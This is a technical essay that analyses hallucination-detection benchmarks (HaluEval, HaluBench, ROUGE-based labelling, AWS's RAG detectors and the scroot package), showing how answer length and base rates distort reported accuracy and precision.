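Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) built *HaluEval* to test whether language models could recognize hallucinations. For the question-answering part, they took 10,000 questions from an older dataset, each with a short source text and a right answer. They had ChatGPT write two false answers to each question and pick the more plausible one to go with the right answer. The instructions for writing the false answers included the right answer and described four ways to go wrong: misunderstanding the question, contradicting the source, being too general or too specific, and drawing a conclusion that the source doesn't support.

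The right answers come from *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018), for which crowd workers wrote questions that combine facts from two Wikipedia articles. One question asks for the former band of a member of Mother Love Bone who died just before the release of the album "Apple". The answer, "Malfunkshun", is copied from one of the articles. Most answers are names, dates or numbers. In a sample of 100, 30 were people, 13 were groups or organizations, 10 were places, 9 were dates and 8 were numbers.

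Li and colleagues tried to limit the length of the false answers by telling ChatGPT to use only about five more words than the right answer. But five extra words is a lot when the right answer has two, and ChatGPT often went over the limit. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) found that the true answers average 2.3 words and the false ones 11.2.

When Li and colleagues asked ChatGPT to tell the true answers from the false ones, it was right only 62.59% of the time, or 76.83% when it also had the source text. They suggested that the false answers looked too much like the true ones. That explanation fits one pair they print, "Conservative" and "Labour Party", but not the average pair.

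### One point for each signal

Ritika's program gives an answer one point for each of four signals:

| Signal | The answer gets a point if | Average, false answers | Average, true answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | its word count is more than 0.1 of the source's | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Unknown words | more than 0.4 of its different words are missing from the source | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| Question overlap | it contains more than 0.2 of the question's different words | 0.39 | 0.02 |
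| Unmatched numbers | more than 0.5 of its numbers are missing from the source | 0.087 | 0.0001 |

The program flags answers that score one or two points and blocks those that score three or four. If every answer with at least one point counts as suspect, precision is 0.71 and recall is 0.96. If only blocked answers count, precision rises to 1.00 and recall falls to 0.38.

Ritika gives no result for a threshold of two points, but the published averages show that it would work better on this dataset. A group's average score equals the share of its answers with at least one point, plus the share with at least two, and so on up to four. False answers average 2.18. Subtracting the shares with at least one point (0.96) and at least three (0.38) leaves 0.84 as the sum of the shares with at least two and with all four. At most 17% of false answers can get the point for numbers, so at most 17% can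 have all four points, and between 67% and 84% have at least two. True answers average only 0.39, and about 39% of them have at least one point (the base-rate calculation below shows why), so almost none can have two. A threshold of two would therefore catch at least two-thirds of the false answers with hardly any false alarms.

The true answers that do get a point probably get it mostly for unknown words, even though people copied most of these answers from the source. One cause is that the program, like Kerb, leaves punctuation attached to words. In the HotpotQA example, "Malfunkshun" ends a sentence in the source, so the program finds no match for it and counts every word of the correct answer as unknown. A correct "yes" also tends to count as unknown, because the source is unlikely to contain it. Stripping punctuation would take one more line of code and would probably remove many of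 the false alarms.

The number signal adds very little. Its average of 0.087 suggests that about 9% of false answers get this point, since most short answers that contain a number contain only one. Ritika credits the signal with catching "The album was released in 2018", where the correct year is 2017. That answer scored 3, so the program would have flagged it on the other two points alone. The program would also flag the same sentence with the correct year, because it would keep at least one of those two points.

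The number signal's one strength is that it almost never counts against a true answer, but this also depends on the dataset. HotpotQA's numbers usually come straight from the text, whereas many correct FinanceBench answers contain calculated figures.

### A rule that only counts characters

In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2025), advises researchers not to use HaluEval at all. Turner and Mark Kurzeja examined the benchmark while working on a Google DeepMind project. They found that a single rule, calling any answer longer than 27 characters false, was right 93.3% of the time on the same question set.

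If half of the answers are false, Ritika's one-point threshold classifies about 78% of them correctly, and the three-point threshold about 69%. The length rule does better without using the source or the question. Turner and Kurzeja chose the cut-off that worked best on the data, but with a single cut-off and thousands of answers, that can't have inflated the result much. On HaluEval's dialogues and summaries, the best length rules reached 82.6% and 67.4%.

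The right and wrong answers are even easier to tell apart when compared side by side. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) reports that picking the shorter answer is right 95.9% of the time on HaluEval. The same rule did worse than guessing on 12 other benchmarks, so short answers are not more truthful in general. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, it was right 12.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

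Namjoo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on six features of each answer, without giving it the question or the source. Three features concern length and variety of wording, and the other three count negations and hedges such as "probably". The classifier's AUROC on HaluEval was 0.973. Without the first three features, it fell to 0.544, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

The problem also affects HaluBench, a later benchmark for hallucination detectors, which takes 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples from HaluEval's question-answering part. On those examples, the six features reached an AUROC of 0.971. A detector could therefore do well on most of HaluBench just by preferring short answers.

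### Padding, or full sentences

Ritika explains the length signal by saying that a model "pads" when it doesn't know the answer. Models may well do this in ordinary use, but these false answers aren't evidence of it, because ChatGPT had the right answer in its instructions when it wrote them. No model wrote the true answers, so they don't show how a model writes when it knows the answer.

A simpler explanation is that three of the four signals detect full sentences. A sentence has more words than a name, often repeats part of the question, and contains words such as "is" and "that", which a short source may lack. The length signal is close to a word count here. The averages imply that a typical source has about 50 words, so an answer needs only six words to get the point. The overlap signal penalizes the same repetition of the question that VRTY rewards.

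Readers can test this by hand with one of Ritika's examples. The question is which US highway leads to Zilpo Road and is also known as Midland Trail. Li and colleagues print the source, a 42-word passage that mentions U.S. Highway 60 and Interstate 64. The third and fourth answers below are false ones from the two publications, and the second and fifth are invented for comparison.

| Answer | Correct? | Length | Unknown words | Question overlap | Unmatched numbers | Score |
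|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Highway 60 | yes | 0.07 | 0 | 0.13 | 0 | 0 |
| U.S. Highway 60 gives access to Zilpo Road. | yes | 0.19 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0 | 3 |
| It's actually Zilpo Road that is known as Midland Trail, not US 60. | no | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0 | 3 |
| U.S. Highway 70 | no | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 1 | 1 |
| Interstate 64 | no | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The program blocks the correct sentence and passes "Interstate 64". Most chatbots would answer with a sentence like the blocked one, but HaluEval's true answers typically don't take that form. The precision of 1.00 is therefore weak evidence of how often the program would block a chatbot's correct answers.

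"U.S. Highway 70" is the only case in the table where a signal detects an actual error. Li and colleagues gave it to ChatGPT as an example of a false answer. If ChatGPT had followed that example closely, the true and false answers would have had the same form, and the number signal would have mattered more.

### Evidence that could separate the two explanations

Some evidence supports Ritika's view that length is a warning sign. *HalluCXR* (2026) tested models that interpret chest X-rays and found that outputs with hallucinations averaged 1,297 characters, compared with 427 for clean ones. Length alone detected hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.782. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) also found that answer length could rival published detectors. These were real outputs, not false answers that a model had been asked to write.

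But a long answer may contain more errors because it makes more claims, even without padding. In the X-ray study, length also failed as a signal on narrow questions with short answers, where its AUROC was 0.449, slightly worse than guessing. Length might be no more useful on HaluEval's questions, which are also narrow, if one model wrote both the true and the false answers.

The most direct test would be to rewrite HaluEval's true answers as sentences and run the program again. "2017" would become "The album was released in 2017", and "U.S. Highway 60" would become the second answer in the table. The true answers should still score much lower than the false ones if the signals detect something about falsehood, but the two groups' scores should move close together if the signals detect sentences. Shortening the false answers to bare names and dates would test the same thing. Ritika doesn't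 report either test.

Namjoo and colleagues ran a similar experiment on TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. Its true answers often start with "No", so they had a language model write new pairs in which the false answers had the negations and hedges, and then checked each pair against sources. According to the project's web page, *judging by the cover*, a classifier based on Llama-3.2-3B and trained on TruthfulQA got only 26.7% of the new items right, evidently because it had learned the style of the answers. Accuracy rose to 45.0% when the team removed from the training set the pairs whose differences in style most gave away the true answer.

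Matching the lengths would take even less work. A developer could keep only the true and false answers with, say, four to six words and compare their scores. The remaining set would be smaller and less typical, but length could no longer account for most of the difference in scores. The groups would still differ in other ways, because people wrote one and ChatGPT wrote the other. A classifier that uses only which words occur in each answer separates them with an AUROC of 0.966, according to *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory*, although length probably helps it too.

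Real answers that people have checked for hallucinations would be better evidence. HaluEval includes 5,000 ChatGPT responses to general requests, each checked by three people, who found hallucinations in 977 (19.5%). The program can't currently score these responses because they don't come with source texts. A developer would need answers from a system that retrieves documents, as in FinanceBench.

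Another dataset could have the same length problem. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) examined 15,443 pairs of financial answers and found that the hallucinated ones averaged 76.5 words and the faithful ones 35.0. Numbers were a much weaker clue, since about 71.1% of the hallucinated answers contained a digit, as did 66.9% of the faithful ones. Ritika's signal is more specific because it looks for numbers that the source lacks, but testing the whole score on these pairs could again end up measuring length.

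### When one answer in twenty is false

The precision of 0.71 would not carry over to most products, even if every signal worked as Ritika describes. EvalScope, a software tool for testing models, has a page titled *HaluEval* that lists a version of the question-answering part with 10,000 items, each with one answer to judge. Ritika's test had the same number of examples. Li and colleagues chose the true or the false answer at random for each question, so about half of the answers should be false.

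In 1,000 such answers, 500 are false and the one-point threshold flags 480 of them. For the precision to be 0.71, it must also flag about 196 of the 500 true answers, because 480/(480 + 196) = 0.71. The false-alarm rate is therefore 196/500, or about 39%. With recall r, false-alarm rate f and base rate b, the general formula is:

precision = (r × b)/(r × b + f × (1 − b))

If 5% of answers are false, this gives:

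(0.96 × 0.05)/(0.96 × 0.05 + 0.39 × 0.95) = 0.11

| False answers per 1,000 | False answers flagged | True answers flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 480 | 196 | 71% |
| 200 | 192 | 314 | 38% |
| 50 | 48 | 372 | 11% |
| 10 | 10 | 388 | 2% |

Ritika accepts that about three in ten flags are false alarms and calls this "a tradeoff, not a flaw". If only 5% of answers were false, almost nine in ten flags would be false alarms. A reviewer would have to read 420 of every 1,000 answers to find 48 false ones, and only 2 of the 580 unflagged answers would be false. A hospital might find that worthwhile, but it would need enough staff to read two-fifths of the chatbot's answers.

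The three-point threshold keeps a much higher precision in this calculation. A precision that rounds to 1.00 allows at most about one false alarm among 500 true answers. If 50 of 1,000 answers were false, the threshold would catch 19 of them and wrongly block no more than about 2 true answers, so its precision would still be at least 90%. That holds only if true answers remain short phrases. If the chatbot writes sentences like the one about Zilpo Road, the false-alarm rate rises and precision falls at every base rate.

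The same formula applies to more expensive detectors. *HALLMARK* (2026) uses it to assess tools that look for made-up citations in research papers. If 2% of citations are made up, only 4.0% of GPT-5.1's flags are correct. When errors are rare, the important measure is the ratio of recall to the false-alarm rate. That ratio is about 2.4 for Ritika's one-point threshold, and the published figures for GPT-5.1 imply about 2.0, though on a quite different task.

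### Moving the score to another product

Ritika warns that the program needs a source text and that, because it matches words, it may miss a false answer that closely paraphrases the source. Ritika also advises developers in specialized fields to retune the program on their own data, which is the most important warning because the thresholds come from HaluEval.

The length signal, for example, depends on the size of the source. If a chatbot retrieves 1,000 words of documents, its answer gets a point only if it is longer than 100 words, so the 13-word false answer about Zilpo Road would no longer get that point. The answer might also lose its point for unknown words, since a longer source contains more common words. The program would then miss more false answers even if the chatbot wrote the same way.

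The test code also differs slightly from the function that Ritika offers for use in products. The test counts all words, while the function counts each distinct word once. Repeated words such as "the" make up more of a long source than of a short answer, so the function tends to give higher length ratios. For example, if a source has 60 words, 45 of them distinct, a five-word answer has a ratio of 0.08 in the test and 0.11 in the function, and the higher ratio gives it a point.

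Ritika suggests logging every score and signal to build a "calibration dataset" over time. But someone has to mark a sample of the answers right or wrong, including some that the program passed, before a developer can use the log to set new thresholds.

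## ROUGE as a yardstick: the 2025 re-evaluation of hallucination detectors

HaluEval's makers knew which answers were false because they had asked for false answers. Many other tests of hallucination detectors use a model's ordinary answers, so someone has to label the wrong ones. Researchers have often done this with ROUGE, a measure of word overlap from 2004. They label each answer by its overlap with the gold answer, then score the detector against those labels. Word overlap was the detector in the earlier cases, but here it is the standard for judging detectors, which can use any method and work without the gold answer. In *The Illusion of Progress*, presented at the EMNLP conference in November 2025, Denis Janiak and colleagues measured how much relying on ROUGE distorts the results.

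### How ROUGE-L scores an answer

Lin, in *ROUGE*, proposed several measures for comparing automatic summaries with summaries by people. ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with or without other words in between. For a gold answer of m words and a model's answer of n words:

recall = LCS/m

precision = LCS/n

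F1 = 2 × LCS/(m + n)

Recall and precision here count matching words, not flagged answers, and F1 is their harmonic mean. Word order matters too, so "police kill the gunman" scores 0.75 against "police killed the gunman", but the same words reordered as "the gunman kill police" score only 0.5.

To test a detector, researchers choose a threshold, often 0.3 or 0.5, and count every answer below it as hallucinated. Two of Janiak and colleagues' examples show how this can go wrong in both directions:

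| Question | Gold answer | Model's answer | Correct? | F1 | Label at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When was *Pride and Prejudice* written? | 1813 | Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813. | yes | 2/(1 + 12) = 0.15 | hallucinated |
| How many episodes are in season 14 of *Grey's Anatomy*? | 24 episodes | 23 episodes. | no | 2/(2 + 2) = 0.50 | correct |

An n-word answer that contains the whole m-word gold answer reaches a ROUGE threshold t only if n is at most m(2 − t)/t. For a one-word gold answer, the limit is five words at a threshold of 0.3 and three at 0.5. If the gold answer is "Paris", the six-word answer "Paris is the capital of France" counts as a hallucination at either threshold.

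The penalty for length comes from precision. In the summarization contests where Lin tested ROUGE, only recall counted, and summaries had set lengths, such as 100 words. By recall alone, the Austen answer would score 1 and "23 episodes" would score 0.5.

### Two sets of labels for the same answers

Janiak and colleagues gave 11,602 questions to two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. The questions came from NQ-Open (real Google searches), TriviaQA and SQuAD. The prompt asked for answers as brief as possible and included no source text. In a second round, it also included five sample questions with short answers.

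Every answer got one label from ROUGE-L, with a threshold of 0.3, and another from GPT-4o-mini, which compared it with the gold answer as an LLM judge. Three people then marked 200 of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open questions. The published rates correspond to these counts:

| | ROUGE | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers labelled hallucinated | 67 of 70 | 67 of 70 |
| Right answers labelled hallucinated | 100 of 130 | 24 of 130 |
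| Precision | 0.40 | 0.74 |
| Recall | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Agreement with people (Cohen's kappa) | 0.14 | 0.72 |

The three people agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.80. ROUGE marked nearly all the wrong answers as wrong, but also most of the right ones. These results contradict a passage in the paper that describes ROUGE as having high precision but missing errors.

The sample exaggerates the problem, because Janiak and colleagues deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed. Measured against the judge's labels across all the answers, ROUGE's average precision was 0.63 for Mistral and 0.73 for Llama. It rose to 0.74 and 0.87 when the prompt included the five example answers, because the models then wrote more like the gold answers. With those examples, Llama's accuracy on NQ-Open was 28.1% by ROUGE and 29.2% by the judge. Without them, Mistral's was 7.8% by ROUGE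 and 39.0% by the judge.

Switching to another automatic measure didn't help much. Janiak and colleagues also tried BLEU, BERTScore, SummaC and UniEval, some of which use trained models to compare meanings. ROUGE's raw scores separated the answers the judge marked right from those it marked wrong better than any of these did, except for UniEval on Llama's answers in the second round.

### Which detectors lost the most

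The team tested six detectors, all of which look for signs of uncertainty in the model that wrote the answer. These are the AUROC values for Mistral's answers to NQ-Open questions, without sample answers in the prompt:

| Detector | What it measures | ROUGE's labels | Judge's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | how unpredictable the model finds the words of its answer | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Length-normalized entropy | uncertainty across ten sampled answers, adjusted for length | 0.718 | 0.645 |
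| Semantic entropy | how much ten sampled answers differ in meaning | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Eigenscore | how much the model's internal states vary between sampled answers | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| eRank | how widely the internal states spread within one answer | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| LogDet | the same kind of spread, calculated differently | 0.628 | 0.508 |
| Answer length | the length of one answer | 0.934 | 0.634 |

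The "45.9%" in the paper's abstract is perplexity's fall, which Janiak and colleagues calculated by dividing the difference of 0.268 by the lower score. The drop is 31% if divided by the higher score, as is more usual. Both figures understate the loss because guessing already scores 0.5. Perplexity scored 0.352 above guessing with ROUGE's labels and 0.084 above it with the judge's, so it lost about three-quarters of its apparent advantage over guessing.

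The paper's conclusion that performance dropped steeply "across all methods" is too broad. For Llama, the three-dataset averages of perplexity and both kinds of entropy were slightly higher with the judge's labels. Semantic entropy changed little for Llama and had the best average for both models with those labels (0.760 for Llama and 0.712 for Mistral).

eRank is a telling case because Janiak and colleagues adapted it for this purpose themselves. On Llama's answers it had the best average of the six with ROUGE's labels (0.765), but it came fourth with the judge's (0.638). They present this candidly as an example of how ROUGE can mislead people who develop detectors.

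### Why length does so well with ROUGE's labels

Answer length beat all six detectors in the ROUGE column. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, had already explained how this can happen. Labelling errors unrelated to a detector's scores pull its AUROC towards 0.5 without favouring one detector over another, but errors from a bias that the labels and the detector share can make a poor detector look good.

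Suppose a model gives 40 right answers and 60 wrong ones, and half of each group are long. Length is then unrelated to correctness, so its true AUROC as a hallucination detector is 0.5. Now suppose ROUGE labels the 20 long right answers as hallucinated and labels the rest correctly. Only the 20 short right answers still count as correct. The other 80 count as hallucinated, and 50 of those are long, so the measured AUROC of length rises to (50 + 30/2)/80 = 0.81. A perfect detector would get (60 + 20/2)/80 = 0.88, only slightly higher than length.

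Several of the tested detectors depend heavily on answer length. With Mistral, the correlation with length was 0.89 for Eigenscore and 0.80 for eRank, compared with 0.63 for semantic entropy. Santilli and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested eight uncertainty measures against seven ways of labelling answers. Length scored well against labels from ROUGE and similar measures but ranked last against labels from LLM judges.

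In Janiak and colleagues' tests, length remained competitive with the detectors even when the judge labelled the answers. With sample answers in the prompt, the average length of Mistral's ten sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.713, higher than every detector except semantic entropy (0.732). For Llama, the variation in length between sampled answers reached 0.751, just above Eigenscore but below perplexity and both entropy measures. An AUROC of 0.71 isn't good, so these results reflect how weak the detectors are as much as how well length works.

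### Longer answers, repeated answers and vague questions

Mistral's wrong answers were on average more than twice as long as its right ones, despite an instruction to be brief. This is better evidence than HaluEval's, because the same model wrote both. Janiak and colleagues suggest that a model adds context to keep a wrong answer coherent and that one error often leads to others. They also suggest that a model may follow the instruction to be brief more reliably when it is confident.

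The 2025 re-evaluation tested whether length itself causes errors by changing the instruction. Mistral's accuracy was 69.7% when the prompt asked for the briefest possible answer, 63.4% when it didn't mention length and 60.4% when it asked for detail. Right and wrong answers to the prompt asking for detail had almost the same average length, so length would have been useless as a detector there.

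The main text concludes that length appears to contribute to hallucination. An appendix argues that it is "not a direct causal factor", since models that reason step by step write more and make fewer mistakes. The appendix is more convincing, because the main experiment changed the instruction, which may affect more than an answer's length. In another test, the team rewrote 1,000 TriviaQA questions to be vaguer. Accuracy fell from 66.4% to 56.4% and the answers got longer, so unclear questions may explain both the errors and the length.

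*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) provides further evidence that longer answers are more often hallucinated. In its one dataset with widely varying answer lengths, one model hallucinated in 27% of the shortest fifth of its answers and 85% of the longest fifth. The detectors in that study showed no consistent dependence on length, though, so not every detector has this problem.

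A simpler experiment shows how easily ROUGE's labels can change. Janiak and colleagues repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers, which added words but no information. On NQ-Open, a detector's AUROC against ROUGE's labels rose from 0.852 to 0.935 after one repetition and 0.964 after four. They don't name the detector, but the starting value matches perplexity's.

Under this formula, repeating a right answer can change its label. If the gold answer is "Paris", "It is Paris" scores 2/(1 + 3) = 0.5 and counts as correct, but the same sentence written twice scores 2/(1 + 6) = 0.29 and counts as hallucinated. As more right answers fail this way, only the shortest ones still count as correct, and a detector sensitive to length can probably pick those out more easily.

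### Errors in the judge's labels

Janiak and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only two models on short questions, that long answers can be accurate and that an LLM judge has biases. They read some of GPT-4o-mini's labels and found occasional mistakes. They also measured how well its labels agreed with those of the larger GPT-4.1. Kappa was between 0.85 and 0.94 on the three main datasets but 0.71 on TruthfulQA, which they then left out. Both judges come from OpenAI and may share some mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement with people.

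They also count a refusal as a hallucination. Llama refused 924 of the 4,150 SQuAD questions in the second round, so more than a fifth of its answers counted as hallucinated although they made no claim. Among later benchmarks, *CHORD* (2026) groups refusals with correct answers, while *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) leaves them out. A detector that flags "I don't know" would therefore be marked right under the 2025 labels but wrong under *CHORD*'s.

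The most direct follow-up is *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026). One person marked 900 answers from three small open models, and a second person marked 300 of them as a check (kappa 0.81). The ROUGE-L threshold that agreed best with the first person's marks was between 0.03 and 0.07, depending on the model, and even at that threshold kappa was only 0.40 to 0.48.

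At a threshold of 0.03, a 65-word answer can count as correct because it contains a one-word gold answer. This prevents most false alarms but lets many errors through. On Mistral's answers, ROUGE labelled only 6 right answers as wrong, but it labelled 83 of the 153 wrong answers as right. A different threshold would therefore not have fixed the earlier tests.

LLM judges did better, but only with suitable instructions. Valjakka and colleagues first told them to count any claim that the gold answer doesn't support as a hallucination. GPT-5.4 then rejected 144 of Mistral's 147 right answers, mostly because they contained extra information, which also lowers ROUGE scores. GPT-5.4 rejected only 40 when the prompt explained that a detail missing from the gold answer can still be true. Claude Opus 4.7 rejected 28 with the first prompt and 24 with the second, so the results depend on the judge as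 well as the prompt. Janiak and colleagues' prompt included a wordy answer marked as correct, which probably made their judge somewhat less likely to reject answers for extra information.

Santilli and colleagues warn of another shared bias, which arises when the same language model both supplies the labels and forms part of the detector. The model's mistakes then affect both the labels and the detector's output, inflating the detector's score. The team recommends checking any judge against human judgments before using it on a new task.

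Better labels don't necessarily reveal better detectors. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) tested 22 detectors on RAGTruth, a set of ordinary model answers labelled by experts. No detector was reliably better than guessing, and every AUROC was between 0.43 and 0.57. Two detectors trained on labelled examples reached about 0.91 on HaluBench. The paper's check for differences in wording found nothing suspicious there, but much of HaluBench comes from HaluEval, where many answers can be classified by their length.

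### What researchers do now

Researchers have only partly moved away from word-overlap labels. Li, Fang and colleagues use GPT-4o-mini to label answers for 17 datasets. *When Answers Stray from Questions* (2026) uses an LLM judge for three datasets but keeps a word-overlap threshold of 0.5 for SQuAD. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) tests a detector related to eRank using ROUGE-L labels with the same threshold. These labels mark a correct four-word answer as wrong if the gold answer has one word, so eRank's sharp drop when an LLM judge labelled the answers is a reason to doubt the related detector's scores.

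Researchers can at least check whether a new detector is just measuring answer length. *The First Token Knows* (2026) calculates the correlation between its detector's confidence and answer length, then removes the part that comes from wrong answers being longer. For Llama's answers, this shrank the correlation from −0.16 to −0.02 on one dataset, but only from −0.23 to −0.18 on TriviaQA. The paper lists the remaining dependence on length as a limitation.

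ROUGE can still save work if people make the final decision. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, wanted a benchmark with many real hallucinations but couldn't have people read everything. They kept questions on which a large model's answer scored below 0.1 against the gold answer, collected answers from two more models and had people check all the answers against the source text. Only 35% of the answers were hallucinated, so using the low scores as labels would have produced many errors. The filter also skips questions where the large model's answer is wrong but worded much like the gold answer, such as "23 episodes" for "24 episodes".

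## Amazon's comparison of word overlap with model-based detectors

The judge in the 2025 re-evaluation could compare each answer with a gold answer. A live product has no gold answers, so its detector has only the question, the chatbot's answer and the documents the chatbot retrieved. *Detect hallucinations for RAG-based systems*, a post on the AI blog of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, compares four detectors for this situation. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means giving a model retrieved documents along with the question. AWS sells access to the kinds of model that three of the four detectors need.

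### How the four detectors work

The token method counts words much as Kerb does, but it gives the share of the answer's distinct words that are missing from the source. The post's prompt for the LLM judge contains three sample statements, two about AWS and one about monkeys, and a word count on them shows how the method behaves. The last two rows of the table are not from AWS's post. The monkey source gives an average height of 150 cm.

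| Statement | Supported? | Missing words | Token score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS is Amazon subsidiary that provides cloud computing services. | yes | 0 of 9 | 0 |
| AWS revenue in 2022 was $80 billion. | no | 5 of 7 | 0.71 |
| Average monkey is 2 meters high and weights 100 kilograms. | no | 6 of 10 | 0.60 |
| On average, monkeys are 250 cm tall. | no | 1 of 7 | 0.14 |
| The typical monkey stands a metre and a half high. | yes | 5 of 9 | 0.56 |

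A threshold of 0.5 would flag both of AWS's unsupported statements, but it would also flag the correct paraphrase and miss a height that is wrong by a metre.

The function in the post doesn't do this calculation. It splits the answer into words but the source into single characters, so only one-character words can match and almost every answer would score close to 1. The function would therefore flag nearly everything, but AWS reports that its token method flagged very little. The test presumably used different code, or the BLEU score that the function also calculates.

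The second detector uses embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network produces for a text, and texts with related meanings tend to get similar lists. The hallucination score is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the answer's embedding and the source's. This method can match "picture" with "painting", but it can miss a wrong number, because a sentence that gives the wrong height for monkeys is still about the height of monkeys. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) shows how much the result depends on the kind of error. On one set of synthetic hallucinations, false answers scored 0.493 on average and faithful ones 0.110, with no overlap between the groups. On HaluEval the averages were 0.332 and 0.302, and the calibrated threshold was so low that it flagged every faithful answer. GPT-4o-mini, acting as a judge, wrongly flagged only 7% of the faithful answers.

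AWS calls its third detector a BERT stochastic checker. It has a language model generate N more answers and uses embeddings to compare each sentence of the original with its counterparts. Low similarity is a warning sign, since invented details tend to change from one attempt to the next. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) describes two versions that use an entailment model instead. SelfCheckGPT-NLI takes the share of new answers that contradict the original, so if the original gives the year 2017 and three of ten new answers give other years, the score is 0.3. Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread:

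entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

Here p₁ is the share of answers in the first group, p₂ the share in the second, and so on. With natural logarithms, ten answers that all mean the same thing give 0, a six-to-four split between two meanings gives 0.67, and ten answers with different meanings give 2.30. None of these methods needs the source text, but they all miss an error that the model repeats every time.

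The fourth detector uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) as an LLM judge. The model reads the source and the statement and returns a number from 0 (directly based on the source) to 1 (not based on it).

### What a missing flag means

AWS ran all four on three datasets, one built from Wikipedia articles and two synthetic, and averaged the results:

| Detector | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Model calls per answer |
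|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token overlap | 0.47 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.02 | one per sentence |
| LLM judge | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.53 | 1 |
| Repeated answers | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.90 | N + 1 |

The post doesn't report the share of wrong answers in the data, but the other figures imply it. With accuracy a, precision p and recall r, the base rate is:

b = (1 − a)/((1 − r) + r × (1 − p)/p)

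The four rows give values between 50% and 55%. They differ slightly, probably because of rounding and averaging. If 530 of 1,000 answers are wrong, the detectors would produce roughly these results:

| Detector | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Not flagged | Wrong share of the unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token overlap | 16 | 1 | 983 | 52% |
| Embedding similarity | 11 | 1 | 988 | 53% |
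| LLM judge | 281 | 18 | 701 | 36% |
| Repeated answers | 477 | 186 | 337 | 16% |

An answer that the token method doesn't flag has a 52% chance of being wrong, compared with 53% when no detector is used. The precision of 0.96 applies only to the 17 flagged answers, not to the other 983. If only one answer in ten were wrong, the same rates would give a precision of about 70% for the token method, 61% for the judge and 20% for repeated answers.

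AWS doesn't give its thresholds either, and a recall of 0.03 may partly reflect a very strict one.

The 0.90 recall for repeated answers may not carry over to a product. If somebody deliberately wrote false answers for the synthetic datasets, fresh answers from a competent model would differ from them. In a product, the same model that made the mistake usually writes the comparison answers, and it may repeat the mistake.

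### Entailment models and scroot

An entailment model is stricter than a similarity score because it checks whether the source supports the answer. *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (Sardana, 2025) gives an example in which the source is "I am in the United States" and the answer is "I am in California". Vectara's HHEM, an entailment model, scores the answer only 0.3 because being in the United States doesn't establish that somebody is in California.

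scroot, a free Python package that Sunny Guntuka released in 2026, applies an entailment model to each claim in an answer. The default model is a version of MiniCheck, which runs on an ordinary processor. The package calls the result groundedness and combines it with four other scores between 0 and 1:

| Part | Weight | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | 0.35 | entailment between the source and each claim |
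| Completeness | 0.25 | embedding similarity with each part of the question |
| Relevance | 0.20 | embedding similarity between question and answer |
| Consistency | 0.15 | entailment model looks for contradictions between sentences |
| Confidence | 0.05 | text patterns |

The composite score is a weighted harmonic mean, so a single low part lowers it much more than it would lower an ordinary weighted average. If groundedness is 0.3 and the other parts are 0.95, the composite is 1/(0.35/0.3 + 0.65/0.95) = 0.54. An ordinary weighted average would be 0.72, above the pass mark of 0.7 in the documentation's example.

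The "confidence" part uses patterns to measure whether the wording is assertive or hedged, not how likely the answer is to be right. More assertive wording raises the composite. The part has a weight of only 5%, but a low score can still have a large effect because the composite is a harmonic mean. If hedging lowers confidence to 0.1 and everything else stays at 0.95, the composite falls to 0.67 and a well-supported answer fails.

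Hedging can also keep a poorly grounded answer from being flagged. The package raises its "hallucination_risk" flag only when groundedness is below 0.5 and confidence is above 0.7, and it raises a separate "ungrounded" flag when groundedness is below 0.3. An answer with groundedness of 0.4 and enough hedges to keep confidence at or below 0.7 gets neither flag.

Guntuka's own benchmark uses 396 samples from SummEval, a collection of machine-written news summaries that experts rated for consistency with the article. It reports an AUROC of 0.991 and a correlation of 0.47 with the experts. These figures look incompatible, but they can both be right if few of the summaries were bad. Suppose the experts' marks were simply good or bad, scroot's scores had no ties and the correlation compares rankings, as the symbol ρ in the documentation suggests. Then:

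ρ = √3 × (2 × AUROC − 1) × √(b × (1 − b))

With 33 bad summaries out of 396, b is 8.3% and ρ is 0.47. Even a perfect detector would reach only 0.48 on such data. It would rank every bad summary below every good one, but it would also rank the 363 good ones against each other, and the experts' marks don't distinguish between those.

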